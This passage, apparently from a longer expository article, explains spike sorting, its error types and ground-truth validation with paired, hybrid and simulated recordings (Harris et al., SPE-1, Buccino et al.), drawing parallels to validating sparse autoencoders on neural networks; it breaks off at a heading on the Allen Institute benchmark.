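# Testing Spike Sorting Against Ground Truth, and What It Teaches About Validating Decompositions of Neural Networks

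## What spike sorting does and what can go wrong

Spike sorting computes the firing times of individual neurons from a voltage recording of the brain. A neuron signals by firing a spike, an electrical pulse in which the voltage across its membrane swings from about −70 millivolts to a positive value and back within about a millisecond. An electrode in the tissue picks up the spikes of several neurons at once, along with background noise. A spike sorting algorithm, or sorter, estimates how many neurons contributed and which of them fired each spike. It outputs a set of units, each a group of spikes that the sorter attributes, correctly or not, to one neuron.

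For a small number of neurons, researchers can independently determine when each neuron fired and so count a spike sorter's mistakes. Few methods for separating mixed signals can be checked this way. Researchers who study the inner workings of artificial neural networks use a mathematically similar method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), but they mostly lack such ground truth for real networks, so the record of spike sorting is of some interest to them.

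### How one electrode records several neurons

Most electrodes used for this purpose sit in the fluid between cells. When a nearby neuron fires, current flows through that fluid and the electrode registers a small, brief change in voltage. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives a peak of 0.1 to 1.0 millivolts beside the cell, falling by a factor of about 2.7 for every 18 to 28 micrometres of distance. At the slower rate of decay, a spike of 500 microvolts beside the cell measures about 84 microvolts at 50 micrometres and about 3 microvolts at 140 micrometres, well under a typical noise level of 10 microvolts.

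*How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?* (Pedreira, Martinez and colleagues, 2012) divides the space around an electrode into three zones. Within about 50 micrometres, spikes are large enough for a sorter to tell neurons apart. From there to about 140 micrometres, spikes still rise above the noise but are too small to separate, and sorters usually pool them as "multiunit" activity. Spikes from farther away blend into the background. The exact limits are open to dispute. Some groups have reported usable spikes from more than 100 micrometres away, but in the recordings of *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings*, no large spike came from a neuron more than 48 micrometres from the probe.

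Even within the inner zone, many neurons produce spikes of similar size. Pedreira and colleagues used the density of neurons in the rat hippocampus, 300,000 per cubic millimetre, to calculate that more than 30 neurons around a single electrode should produce spikes between 60 and 70 microvolts. These neurons can't be separated by spike size alone, but spike shape helps because the waveform that reaches the electrode depends on the neuron's branching, orientation and distance.

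More electrodes help further, because two neurons that look alike from one contact will usually look different from another. A tetrode is a bundle of four recording contacts, typically 25 to 50 micrometres apart. Silicon probes have one or more columns of contacts along a thin shank. The best-known, Neuropixels 1.0, has 960 contacts along roughly 4 millimetres, of which 384 can record at the same time, according to *Multiregion neuronal activity*. The contacts lie in rows of two, with 20 micrometres between rows, so a single spike appears on several neighbouring contacts and each contact picks up spikes from many neurons. At 30,000 samples per second per contact, the probe records more than 11 million numbers every second. For tissue outside the body, such as a piece of retina, researchers use flat grids of electrodes.

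### The sorting pipeline

*Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* (Rey, Pedreira and Quian Quiroga, 2015) describes the classic sequence of steps, which starts with filtering. The raw voltage contains the local field potential, slow waves that come from the input currents of many cells in the surrounding tissue. A filter that passes only frequencies between about 300 and 3,000 hertz removes most of these waves and leaves the spikes.

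Detection comes next, usually by a threshold: the sorter marks every moment at which the voltage exceeds some multiple of the noise, typically three to five times its standard deviation. A low threshold lets in noise and a high one loses small spikes. The noise level itself takes some care to estimate, because the spikes are part of the signal from which it has to come. The standard deviation of the whole trace grows when neurons fire large spikes often, which would push the threshold up in just the recordings with the most to find. Rey and colleagues recommend the estimate

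$$\hat\sigma = \frac{\mathrm{median}(|X|)}{0.6745},$$

where $X$ is the filtered voltage. Spikes fill only a small share of the recording, so they hardly move the median, and the constant 0.6745 converts it to a standard deviation if the noise is Gaussian.

The sorter cuts out two or three milliseconds of voltage around each detected event. At 24,000 samples per second, that gives 50 to 70 numbers per contact, too many for most clustering methods to handle well. Feature extraction reduces them to a few, commonly through principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the waveforms vary most and keeps the first two or three. Rey and colleagues point out that these directions are not necessarily the ones that best separate two neurons.

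Each spike is now a point in a space of a few dimensions, and spikes from the same neuron should land close together. A clustering step groups the points, and each group is called a unit. For a long time people drew the boundaries by hand. Automatic methods rely on assumptions of their own. For example, one that models each neuron's spikes as a Gaussian cloud will tend to split an irregular cloud into several units.

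Clustering also has trouble with overlaps. If two neurons fire within a fraction of a millisecond of each other, their waveforms add, and the sum can land far from either neuron's cluster. Such overlaps are common in some tissue. *A Model-Based Spike Sorting Algorithm for Removing Correlation Artifacts in Multi-Neuron Recordings* (Pillow, Shlens and colleagues, 2013) cites work on the retina in which synchronous spikes made up as much as 60% of all spikes.

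Many modern sorters use template matching to separate overlapping spikes. A template is the average shape of one neuron's spike across the electrodes. The sorter compares all templates with the recording, subtracts the best match, and searches what is left, until nothing fits well enough. Subtracting a large spike can reveal a small one hidden under it. The sorter SpyKING CIRCUS, which Yger, Spampinato and colleagues (2018) presented in *A spike sorting toolbox for up to thousands of electrodes*, uses clustering only to build the list of templates. Template matching makes the final assignment of spikes to neurons, so the edges of the clusters matter less.

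Kilosort4, a widely used sorter that Pachitariu, Sridhar and colleagues (2024) described in *Spike sorting with Kilosort4*, adds another round of clustering. It uses templates to find the spikes and subtract overlapping ones, then discards the templates and clusters the cleaned spikes from scratch. The new clustering deliberately produces too many small clusters, which the algorithm then merges. It keeps two clusters separate only if the distribution of their spikes has two distinct peaks along the line that best separates them and their firing times look independent. The timing test relies on the refractory period, a pause of about two or three milliseconds after each spike in which a neuron cannot fire again. If two clusters never fire within that interval of each other, their spikes probably come from one neuron.

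Spike sorting assumes that a neuron's spike keeps its shape, but the recorded shape often changes because of drift, the movement of the tissue relative to the electrodes. *A Modular Implementation to Handle and Benchmark Drift Correction* (Garcia, Windolf and colleagues, 2024) describes two typical causes: tissue slowly relaxes after a probe is inserted, and the equipment or the animal sometimes jolts. On a Neuropixels probe, a shift of 20 micrometres moves a neuron's largest signal by a full row of contacts. Correction methods estimate each spike's depth along the probe, group these depths into windows of about two seconds, and look for the shift that best aligns the windows. They then interpolate between contacts to estimate what the probe would have recorded without drift.

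### A sum of templates and a sum of directions

Behind template matching stands an explicit model of the recording. In simplified form, the model of Yger and colleagues is

$$V(t) = \sum_{j}\sum_{i} a_{ij}\, w_j(t - t_{ij}) + e(t).$$

Here $V(t)$ is the list of voltages on all electrodes at time $t$, $w_j$ is the template of neuron $j$, $t_{ij}$ is the time of its $i$-th spike, $a_{ij}$ is the size of that spike relative to the template, and $e(t)$ is noise. The recording is a sum of templates, with a copy of each placed at each time its neuron fired, plus noise. The full version gives every neuron a second waveform, so that its spikes can vary in shape as well as size. The sum is sparse, meaning that almost every neuron is silent at any instant. At a sampling rate of 20,000 per second, even a fast neuron firing 40 times a second spikes in only one time step in 500.

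Now take an artificial network such as a language model. As it processes a piece of text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment, called an activation vector. An SAE is a second, smaller model that learns to rebuild such vectors from a few active directions out of a large set:

$$x = \sum_{l} f_l\, d_l + b + \varepsilon.$$

The activation vector is $x$, the $d_l$ are the learned directions, the $f_l$ measure how strongly each direction is active (most are zero), $b$ is a constant offset, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of $x$ that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. A latent is one learned direction together with its activity. Researchers hope that each latent recovers a feature, a real variable that the network represents, such as whether the text is in French.

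In both equations, only the left-hand side is observable. The method has to estimate the sources (templates or directions), their activity and their number together. Both fields handle this by penalising activity as well as misfit. Pillow and colleagues minimise the squared reconstruction error, adjusted for the structure of the noise, plus a penalty for every spike, which is larger for neurons that seldom fire. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the usual SAE objective as squared error plus a penalty on active latents, although several designs instead cap the number of active latents. The two fields also share an algorithm, matching pursuit. Kilosort uses a form of it to match and subtract templates, and one SAE design, the Matching Pursuit SAE, picks its latents one at a time in the same way.

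A spike sorting template has a duration and can start at any moment, whereas an SAE treats each activation vector separately. More importantly, voltages from different neurons add in the tissue to a good approximation as a matter of physics, whereas the Linear Representation Hypothesis, which holds that a network's activations are sums of feature directions, is a conjecture.

Even where the model holds, a good reconstruction does not show that the sources are right. If two neurons always fire together, a single template equal to $w_1 + w_2$ reproduces their combined voltage exactly. It uses one spike per event instead of two, so the penalty on activity favours the wrong answer. The same is true of two features that are always active together. If a neuron's spikes change shape during a rapid series, two templates, one for the early spikes and one for the late, will fit its voltage better than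 a single average would, but they count one neuron as two. Leaving out a neuron can also add very little reconstruction error. A neuron that fires once every ten seconds, with spikes lasting two milliseconds, affects only 0.02% of the recording. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a corresponding gap between reconstruction and correctness in SAEs trained on artificial data, where the design with the most faithful latents reconstructed poorly.

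### The kinds of error

Some errors affect single spikes. A unit can lack a spike that its neuron fired (a *missed spike*) or contain one that the neuron did not fire (a *false spike*). In a simulation reported by Pedreira and colleagues, a neuron fired 1,063 times, and a human operator using sorting software obtained a unit with 1,062 of those spikes and one from a different neuron. A false spike can also be noise that crossed the threshold.

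Other errors concern whole units. In a *merge*, one unit contains the spikes of several neurons. Another simulation by Pedreira and colleagues contained six neurons near the electrode, but the operator found only four units. Three units matched one neuron each, and the fourth combined the remaining three neurons, which had very similar waveforms. When the researchers sorted those three neurons without the others, they separated them correctly, so the presence of the other neurons was partly responsible for the error. A merge can badly mislead an experimenter. For example, neighbouring neurons in the rat hippocampus often fire when the animal is in quite different places, so a unit that merges two of them would look like one neuron that responds to both places.

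A *split* is the opposite error, in which one neuron's spikes are spread over several units. Neurons that fire in bursts are prone to splits because their spikes usually get smaller during a burst, and a clustering algorithm may put the large and small ones in separate groups. Drift has a similar effect over a longer time, when a neuron's waveform at the end of a session no longer resembles its waveform at the start.

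A *spurious unit* corresponds to no neuron. Pillow and colleagues describe how overlapping spikes can create one. If two neurons often fire together, their summed waveforms may form a separate cluster, which the sorter reports as a third neuron. Finally, a *missed neuron* is one that no unit represents. Its spikes may be too small to cross the threshold, or too few to form a visible cluster. A neuron that fires once every ten seconds produces only 60 spikes in a ten-minute recording, and a larger cluster nearby can easily absorb them.

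To count such errors, researchers need ground truth, meaning spike times known independently of the sorter. In a simulated recording, a computer generates the entire voltage trace, so the source of every spike is known. In a hybrid recording, researchers add spikes to real data at times they choose. In a paired recording, a second electrode, in or against one of the neurons, records that neuron's spikes directly while the ordinary electrodes record the mixture. Paired recordings are the most direct test and the most laborious. As Magland, Jun and colleagues (2020) note in *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters*, each typically yields the true spike times of just one neuron, while a hybrid or simulated recording can supply them for ten to a hundred times as many neurons.

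## Recording one neuron twice to learn its true spike times

The second electrode in a paired recording is a fine glass pipette that touches a single neuron. Some experimenters push a sharp pipette through the membrane and measure the voltage inside the cell. Others press a blunter pipette against the membrane and apply gentle suction until it sticks. They can then break through to the inside (whole-cell patch clamp) or leave the membrane intact and record from its surface, which is called cell-attached, loose-patch or juxtacellular recording. With any of these methods, the neuron's own spikes are usually much larger than everything else in the pipette's signal. In one example from *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings*, a pipette resting on a neuron picked up spikes of about 4 millivolts. On the array, 51 micrometres away, the same spikes were so small that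 their shape was clear only after averaging many of them.

### From two electrodes to an error count

Both electrodes have to be beside the same neuron, deep in tissue where nobody can see them. An aiming error of 50 micrometres can put the neuron out of the array's useful range and ruin the experiment. *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings* used a separate motorised arm for each electrode. Even after careful mechanical alignment, the positions of the two arms disagreed by 76 micrometres on average. Measuring the disagreement at 15 points and correcting for it in software reduced the error to about 10 micrometres.

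Allen, Moore-Kochlacs and colleagues (2018), in *Automated in vivo patch-clamp evaluation of extracellular multielectrode array spike recording capability*, used a robot to advance the pipette in steps of 2 micrometres while sending voltage pulses through it. The array picked up stronger pulses as the pipette came closer, so the software could use their strength on each contact to estimate the remaining distance and stop the pipette before it hit the array. Before the team had this estimate, the pipette hit the array 13 times while they obtained 35 recordings.

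The two recordings then need a common clock. Some laboratories digitise both signals on one system, and others send a regular pulse to two systems and line up the pulses afterwards. A biological offset remains, because a spike peaks at different moments inside and outside the neuron. Harris, Henze and colleagues (2000), in *Accuracy of Tetrode Spike Separation*, found that this delay varied by as much as 1 millisecond, depending on where the pipette entered the cell, but stayed constant within a recording. Experimenters can therefore measure it once per recording and subtract it.

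Averaging the array's voltage around every spike in the pipette's signal gives the shape of the neuron's spike on each contact. Noise unrelated to the neuron shrinks by the square root of the number of spikes, so averaging over 400 spikes reduces it twentyfold. The average confirms that the array can pick up the neuron, but a sorter has to find each spike in the unaveraged voltage.

Finally, the researchers run the sorter on the array recording alone and compare its output with the pipette's spike times. A spike in the unit counts as correct if it falls within a short window around a true one. If $n_{\text{match}}$ spikes match, the two error rates are

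$$\text{false} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{match}}}{n_{\text{unit}}}, \qquad \text{missed} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{match}}}{n_{\text{true}}},$$

where $n_{\text{unit}}$ is the number of spikes in the unit and $n_{\text{true}}$ the number that the neuron fired. Subtracting the first rate from one gives the unit's precision, and subtracting the second gives its recall.

A wider window gives a sorter credit for more coincidences. Harris and colleagues allowed 0.25 milliseconds on either side of a true spike, and Allen and colleagues allowed 1 millisecond. If an unrelated neuron fires 20 times a second, one of its spikes will fall by chance within the wider window for about 4% of the true spikes and within the narrower one for about 1%.

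### Nine people sort the same recordings

Before 2000, nobody had measured the error rates of spike sorting against an independent record of this kind. To do so, Harris and colleagues recorded 33 neurons in the hippocampus of 30 anaesthetised rats, with a pipette inside the neuron and a tetrode outside. For the sorting test they picked six data sets that contained enough spikes for reliable statistics and covered a range of difficulty. The six data sets came from only three neurons, and data sets 3 to 6 all came from one neuron recorded under different conditions.

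Nine operators sorted the recordings by hand, though not every operator sorted every data set. The software described each spike by 12 numbers, three principal components for each of the tetrode's four wires. Operators plotted two of these numbers at a time, drew polygons around the clusters, and switched between plots to refine the boundaries. The software also displayed waveforms and the timing of spikes within and between clusters.

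The operators' error rates were typically between 0 and 30%. The table shows their averages in per cent, along with the results of a semi-automatic method that the team tested on the same data.

| Data set | Spike size (µV) | True spikes | Operators: false | Operators: missed | Semi-automatic: false | Semi-automatic: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1,952 | 10.8 | 16.7 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
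| 2 | 76 | 2,462 | 9.2 | 11.5 | 0.2 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 117 | 690 | 0.7 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 (bursting) | 68 | 1,682 | 11.7 | 16.2 | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 71 | 1,420 | 0.8 | 17.5 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 59 | 1,010 | 4.4 | 21.9 | 4.3 | 7.5 |

Large spikes were the easiest to sort, but results varied widely between operators, which the averages don't show. On data set 1, one operator drew a generous boundary and got a unit with 31.2% false spikes and only 1.9% missed, while a more cautious operator got 3.8% false and 26.7% missed. The same people tended to be generous or cautious across data sets, so two laboratories could have drawn different conclusions from the same recording because of who sorted it. On data set 6, one operator produced no unit for the neuron.

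The semi-automatic method started with AutoClass, a general-purpose clustering program. It tended to produce too many clusters, so a person then merged those that appeared to come from the same neuron, judging by their position and the relative timing of their spikes. Error rates fell to between 0 and 8%. The sum of the method's false and missed rates was lower than every operator's on every data set, except for one operator who had 1.4% false and 1.3% missed on data set 3, the easiest.

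Harris and colleagues traced the difference to the scatter plots. For each spike, they computed its distance from the centre of the neuron's cluster in all 12 dimensions, scaled by how widely the cluster spread in each direction. A good boundary should include near spikes and exclude distant ones. In 46 of 48 sorting sessions, the spikes that operators had wrongly included were farther out, on average, than the ones they had wrongly left out. The boundaries looked sensible on a two-dimensional plot, and an operator could easily have concluded that the only way to include fewer false spikes was to miss more real ones. The recording contained the information needed to do better, but operators could not see all 12 dimensions at once.

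### The best ellipsoid error rate

A poor result can mean that the sorter is bad or that the recording is. To tell these apart, Harris and colleagues trained a classifier on the true answers and measured how well it could pick out the neuron's spikes. They called the result the best ellipsoid error rate. The classifier computes a score for each spike from its features $x_1, \dots, x_{12}$:

$$s(x) = c + \sum_{i} a_i x_i + \sum_{i \le j} b_{ij}\, x_i x_j.$$

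The classifier assigns the spike to the neuron if the score is high enough. Because the score contains squares and products of the features, the boundary can be an ellipsoid around the neuron's cluster, with any centre, size and tilt. With 12 features, the classifier has to learn 12 coefficients $a_i$ and 78 coefficients $b_{ij}$. The team trained it on the even-numbered spikes and tested it on the odd-numbered ones, then did the reverse, so that it could not do well by memorising the labels.

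Since false and missed spikes trade off against each other, no single boundary is best for every purpose. The training therefore minimised a weighted average,

$$\lambda \cdot \text{false} + (1-\lambda)\cdot\text{missed},$$

and the team repeated it for many values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The results form a curve that gives the lowest missed rate the classifier could reach at each false rate. On the same graph, an operator's distance from the curve represents error that better sorting could have avoided. The height of the curve itself represents error that comes from the recording and the chosen features.

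Every operator did worse than the classifier did with all 12 features. They did about as well as the classifier did with only the spike's height on each wire, or with only the first principal component. The semi-automatic method came close to the classifier's 12-feature curve on all six data sets.

The curves also show how much extra wires and extra features help. With only the best of the tetrode's wires, the classifier typically made about twice as many errors as with all four, and with only one of the worst wires, both error rates exceeded 50%. In data set 2, a neighbouring neuron's spikes had almost the same relative sizes across the four wires as the recorded neuron's, so spike height could not separate the two. Their waveforms differed in shape, and the second principal component captured that difference.

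The best ellipsoid error rate is not a true lower limit on how few errors a sorter can make. Harris and colleagues point out that even for perfectly ellipsoidal clusters, the ideal boundary may consist of several curved surfaces. Yger and colleagues, who used the measure to test SpyKING CIRCUS, add that an ellipsoid poorly describes a neuron that fires in bursts or drifts, and that it will probably exclude spikes that overlap with another neuron's. A sorter that subtracts one spike to uncover another could in principle have a lower error rate.

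It is still a useful yardstick, as the results of Yger and colleagues show. They averaged the false and missed rates into one error rate. For neurons with large spikes in the retina, the classifier made 2.7% errors and the sorter 4.8%. For neurons with smaller spikes, the rates were 11.1% and 15.2%. In recordings from rat cortex, most of the neurons had spikes so small on the array that the classifier averaged 64.0% errors, against 67.8% for the sorter. The sorter's error rate would look like a serious failure on its own, but these neurons are a poor test of the sorter because even a method trained on the answers could not reliably find their spikes.

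### Errors that would be hard to see without the pipette

The most contaminated unit in the study by Harris and colleagues was one operator's unit from data set 4, in which 43.4% of the spikes were false. Experimenters commonly check for contamination with an autocorrelogram, a histogram of the time differences between all pairs of spikes in a unit. A single neuron's refractory period leaves a gap around zero. This unit had some spikes in the gap, but they looked negligible beside the tall peaks on either side.

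The peaks came from bursts, in which the neuron fired about 200 times a second. Each spike in a burst follows the last at a nearly fixed delay, so many intervals fall in a few bins of the histogram. The peaks' height depends on how regular the bursts are and has little to do with contamination. The proper comparison is with the histogram's level at long delays, which reflects the unit's overall firing rate.

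To demonstrate the trap, the team simulated two independent neurons that fired in bursts, each averaging 2.5 spikes a second, and pooled their spikes. The pooled unit's histogram was about half as high in the refractory gap as at long delays, as expected when half the spikes come from a different neuron, but the gap looked clean next to the burst peaks. For neurons that fire slowly, or in short recordings, the gap may contain too few spikes for even the proper comparison with long delays to work.

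Another operator sorted the same data set and made the opposite mistake. The neuron's spikes shrank during each burst, which stretched its cluster into a long streak. The operator split the streak in two, with the early spikes of each burst in one cluster and the late ones in the other. The resulting unit had just 2.3% false spikes, a lower rate than four of the other seven operators achieved on that data set, but it lacked 67.3% of the neuron's spikes. It would have scored well on a test of purity, but an experimenter who relied on it would have missed spikes depending on their position in the burst.

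Spikes in the late cluster repeatedly followed spikes in the early one, so a histogram of the delays between the two clusters had large, lopsided peaks. The split was therefore detectable by comparing units, though not by inspecting one unit alone. Harris and colleagues left this split out of the operators' averages, so the table excludes the most severe case of missed spikes.

Errors also bunched in time. The hippocampus occasionally produces sharp waves, brief events in which many neurons fire nearly at once, accompanied by a fast ripple in the local voltage. For the neuron of data set 1, both types of error rose as high as 50% during these events. The best ellipsoid error rate also rose, so better sorting of the same features could not have prevented all of the extra errors.

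The team concluded that spikes from other neurons were overlapping the neuron's own during ripples. Its average waveform was nearly identical inside and outside ripples, which argues against distortion by the ripple itself, but the waveform's variability doubled inside them. False spikes increased more than missed ones, probably because neurons that are silent most of the time fire then. The team estimated that more than 100 neurons lay within range of a tetrode in this region, while experimenters usually obtained fewer than ten units. When the remaining neurons fire, their spikes can be assigned to other neurons' units.

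This is a serious problem for studies of how neurons act together, because a unit's error rate may be acceptable overall but several times higher during the synchronous activity being studied. Without the pipette recording, the extra spikes could easily be mistaken for a real increase in the neuron's firing.

### Later recordings and the effect of distance

Tetrodes have since given way to larger arrays in many laboratories, and several teams have made paired recordings to match.

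| Data set | Tissue | Array | Neurons or recordings | How many gave usable spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings* | Rat cortex | Silicon probes, 32 or 128 contacts | 23 neurons within 200 µm | 2 that a sorter could separate well, by the analysis of Yger and colleagues |
| Allen and colleagues | Mouse visual cortex | Silicon probes, 64 to 256 contacts | 51 recordings | 12 with spikes of at least 50 µV |
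| Yger and colleagues | Mouse retina, outside the body | Flat grid, 252 contacts | 18 neurons | Most |
| SPE-1 (2018) | Rat cortex | Neuropixels, 384 contacts | 43 neurons | 21 with a clear average spike |

Distance explains much of the loss. In *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings*, neurons between 50 and 150 micrometres from the probe produced average spikes of only 5 to 38 microvolts. Beyond 150 micrometres, no recognisable spike remained even after averaging. Two recordings in that paper show how spike size affects detection, the first step of sorting. For a neuron with a large spike, a standard detection program marked 386 events on the array within half a millisecond of the neuron's 348 true spikes, so it probably found all of them plus a few dozen coincidental events. For a neuron with a small spike, it marked 35 events for 150 true spikes.

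In SPE-1, distance alone did not determine spike size. The pipettes were 10 to 144 micrometres from the nearest contact. Fourteen neurons less than 50 micrometres away produced small or undetectable spikes, while three others, 60 to 100 micrometres away, produced spikes above 200 microvolts. Some of the distances may be wrong, since a probe can bend as it enters the brain, but the type of neuron probably matters too. Five neurons that appeared to be inhibitory had a median spike of 13 microvolts, compared with 64 for the excitatory ones, at similar distances. With a threshold of seven times the noise on the nearest contact, the experimenters detected more than half of the spikes from only nine of the 43 neurons.

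For the 12 neurons that Allen and colleagues selected, a very low threshold, at twice the noise, caught at least 97% of every neuron's spikes. It also let in tens of thousands of other deflections, and telling them apart was harder than detecting the spikes. Bursts made detection harder. It improved significantly when the team kept only the first spike of each burst, particularly for neurons that seemed to lie in the deeper layers of the cortex. In data set 4 of Harris and colleagues, the bursts came from current that the experimenters injected through the pipette. But most of Allen and colleagues' mouse neurons fired without injected current while the animal faced a screen with moving patterns, so the problem is not just a product of artificial stimulation. Combining the signals of more contacts also made the spikes easier to detect.

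Paired recordings are slow to make, so researchers often reuse existing ones. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking spike source localization algorithms in high density probes*, used SPE-1 to compare methods that estimate where in the tissue a spike originated. They kept only 11 of its 43 pairs, the ones with the best signals and the surest match between pipette and probe. A method based on the physics of how voltage declines with distance was more accurate than a simple weighted average of the contacts' positions on simulated recordings, but less accurate on the paired recordings. They attribute this difference to the greater noise in real data. If they had used only simulations, they would have recommended the wrong method for recordings like these.

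### Which errors paired recordings leave untested

The four later data sets and the one from Harris and colleagues contain about 170 neurons, but only a few dozen of them produced spikes on the array large enough to test a sorter. So few neurons allow only loose conclusions. If a sorter handled ten out of ten neurons well, its failure rate on neurons of the same kind could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

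That calculation also assumes a random sample, and these neurons are far from random. The experimenters could only use a neuron that survived contact with the pipette and fired often enough to analyse. In SPE-1, if a neuron was silent, they tried to stimulate it and moved on if it stayed silent. Allen and colleagues concentrated on the largest spikes in their set. Nearly all the recordings from living animals took place under anaesthesia. The usable pairs therefore include few neurons that fire rarely or have small spikes, which are the ones a sorter is most likely to miss. Harris and colleagues deliberately included difficult cases, but the published error rates are probably still lower than those for an average neuron near the electrodes.

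The pipette can also change how the neuron fires, either through the current experimenters inject or through the fluid inside it. The fluid used for SPE-1 was rich in potassium, which makes neurons near the tip more excitable and raises their firing rates. The pipette's own record is also imperfect. Yger and colleagues had to adjust the threshold for detecting its spikes by hand in each recording. In two pairs from *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings*, the shape of the pipette's signal suggested that the tip had not made full contact with the membrane. These problems should add only small errors for most pairs, but they matter when two sorters differ by a percentage point or less.

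Many of the recordings are also short. The retina recordings lasted five minutes, and the rat cortex recordings that Yger and colleagues reused lasted four to ten. The team saw no strong drift in these sessions, so an experimenter who wants to follow neurons for hours while the tissue moves can learn little from their error rates.

The most basic restriction is that the true spike times are known for only one neuron. When Yger and colleagues tested a procedure for merging units that belong together, they could check its decisions about the neuron recorded with the pipette, but they could not tell whether it was right to merge units from other neurons. The test also cannot detect spurious units. If a sorter reports 200 units and one matches the known neuron, its score is the same whether each of the other 199 follows a real neighbour, mixes several neurons or corresponds to nothing.

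## Adding known spikes to real or simulated recordings

To test a sorter on thousands of neurons, researchers have to add the spikes themselves, either to a real recording, which makes it a hybrid, or to a simulated one. *Generation module*, part of the documentation for the open-source spike sorting package SpikeInterface, describes the trade-off. In a simulated recording, the ground truth is exact. A hybrid recording has real noise, but its builder needs realistic spikes to add.

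### How to build a hybrid recording

The builder starts with a real recording $V(t)$ and adds a few artificial neurons:

$$V_{\text{hybrid}}(t) = V(t) + \sum_{j}\sum_{i} a_{ij}\, w_j\big(t - t_{ij};\; z_j + \hat d(t_{ij})\big).$$

The templates $w_j$, spike times $t_{ij}$ and spike sizes $a_{ij}$ mean the same as in the model behind template matching, but each template now also depends on the neuron's position. The neuron starts at depth $z_j$ along the probe, and $\hat d(t)$ estimates how far the tissue has drifted by time $t$. The builder chooses or computes everything in the sum, so the true spike times are known exactly.

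In *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data*, Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) automated this procedure at the Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics. Each of their choices affects how hard the test is and which errors it can reveal.

They drew templates at random from a public library. For Neuropixels 1.0 probes, the library holds 2,183 templates from 37 probe insertions by the International Brain Laboratory. For the newer Neuropixels 2.0, they used 5,694 templates from Neuropixels Ultra, a probe with much denser contacts, and interpolated to estimate what the sparser probe would have recorded. Such libraries usually come from recordings that somebody has already sorted, so they favour neurons that a sorter can isolate. They also did not match templates to brain regions, so a spike shape from one region could be assigned to a neuron in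 another.

Next, they rescaled each template to a size between 50 and 200 microvolts. This range leaves out many real neurons, including most of the apparently inhibitory ones in SPE-1. Rescaling also changes a spike's size without changing its spread across the contacts. A real neuron with a small spike is often far from the probe, so its signal covers the nearby contacts fairly evenly, but a shrunken template keeps the sharp peak of a neuron close to the probe.

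A neuron in a crowded layer is harder to sort than one in a quiet stretch of tissue, so the position of each artificial neuron matters. The team kept the Neuropixels 1.0 templates at their original depths. They moved the Neuropixels 2.0 templates to random depths within the middle 90% of the depths where they had detected real spikes, so that every artificial neuron stayed inside the active tissue. They did not try to match the density of real neurons, but they list doing so as a possible improvement.

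The spike times came from a Poisson process with an average of 15 spikes a second, so the chance of a spike did not depend on what the neuron or its neighbours had just done. At that rate a neuron fires about 54,000 times in an hour, compared with 360 times for one that fires every ten seconds, so the added neurons form large clusters. They don't fire in bursts, and their spikes coincide with those of other neurons only by chance. Harris and colleagues found some of the worst errors during bursts and during the synchronous activity of sharp waves, and a hybrid recording with Poisson spikes largely leaves out both. Buccino and colleagues suggest making the added spikes follow the activity of nearby neurons.

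The added neurons also have to drift. The team estimated how the tissue moved with DREDge, which allows for different shifts at different depths, and moved each template accordingly before adding it. Without this step, the artificial neurons would have stayed still while their neighbours moved. A sorter that corrected the drift properly would then have shifted the artificial neurons away from their true position and scored worse.

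Finally, the builder has to decide how many neurons to add. With too many, the recording loses the properties that made it worth using, because each added neuron increases the number of spikes and overlaps, and independent spikes dilute any coordination among the real neurons. Buccino and colleagues added ten per recording. In one of their ordinary sessions, six probes yielded 4,563 units, or about 760 per probe, so ten more is an increase of about 1.3%. To get enough added neurons for statistics, they made five versions of each recording, each with ten newly chosen neurons, and sorted each version separately.

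### Hybrids that reuse a real neuron's spikes

Other methods avoid random spike times by taking whole spike trains from real neurons. SHYBRID, a program with a graphical interface, moves a real unit to a different part of the same probe. The user starts with a recording that somebody has sorted and checked by hand, and picks a unit that appears to come from one neuron. The program averages the unit's spikes into a template, sets the template to zero on contacts that carry only noise, and calculates how much to scale it to fit each spike. Overlapping spikes and sorting errors make some of these scaling factors unrealistic, so the user sets lower and upper limits. The user then chooses a new place for the unit. A busy part of the probe makes the test harder because more spikes overlap there.

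Moving the unit solves a problem with using old sorting results as truth. Suppose the first sorting found 900 of a neuron's 1,000 spikes. If the user left the unit in place and treated those 900 as the truth, a better sorter that found all 1,000 would appear to have made 100 false detections. After the move, the 100 missed spikes remain at the old location, and the new location has exactly the 900 known spikes. The method works best on probes with regularly spaced contacts, where a template is still realistic after a shift.

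In *Consensus-Based Sorting of Neuronal Spike Waveforms*, Fournier, Mueller and colleagues (2016) recorded from the cortex of an anaesthetised turtle with two arrays at once and added units from one array to the recording from the other. Each added spike was a copy of the unit's template, with random variation in size (a standard deviation of 10%). Both arrays recorded during the same visual stimulation, so the added neurons' activity was realistically related to activity in the rest of the cortex.

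Their sorter failed on two of the added units, for which the rates of false and missed spikes summed to 40% and 39%. Both units had templates very similar to those of real neurons in the recording. The team had not planned this difficulty, and a simulation would have included it only if some of the simulated neurons happened to have such similar templates.

Fournier and colleagues also used a paired recording to build a test with many more coincident spikes than the original recording contained. They took a tetrode recording with a known neuron, copied it eight times with time shifts of about 100 milliseconds, and treated the copies as one 32-contact recording with eight known neurons. The sorter correctly assigned all 48 true spikes that occurred within 0.6 milliseconds of another true spike. This test is easier than separating two neighbouring neurons that fire together, because each copy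 had its own four contacts, so coincident spikes from different copies never added up on the same contact.

Researchers have also used the word "hybrid" for much simpler test data. *Action Potential Waveform Variability Limits Multi-Unit Separation in Freely Behaving Rats* (2012) combined 500 spike waveforms from one neuron with 500 from another and ran commercial sorting software on the result. A file like that can test clustering, but it doesn't really test detection and contains no overlapping spikes.

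### The Allen Institute benchmark

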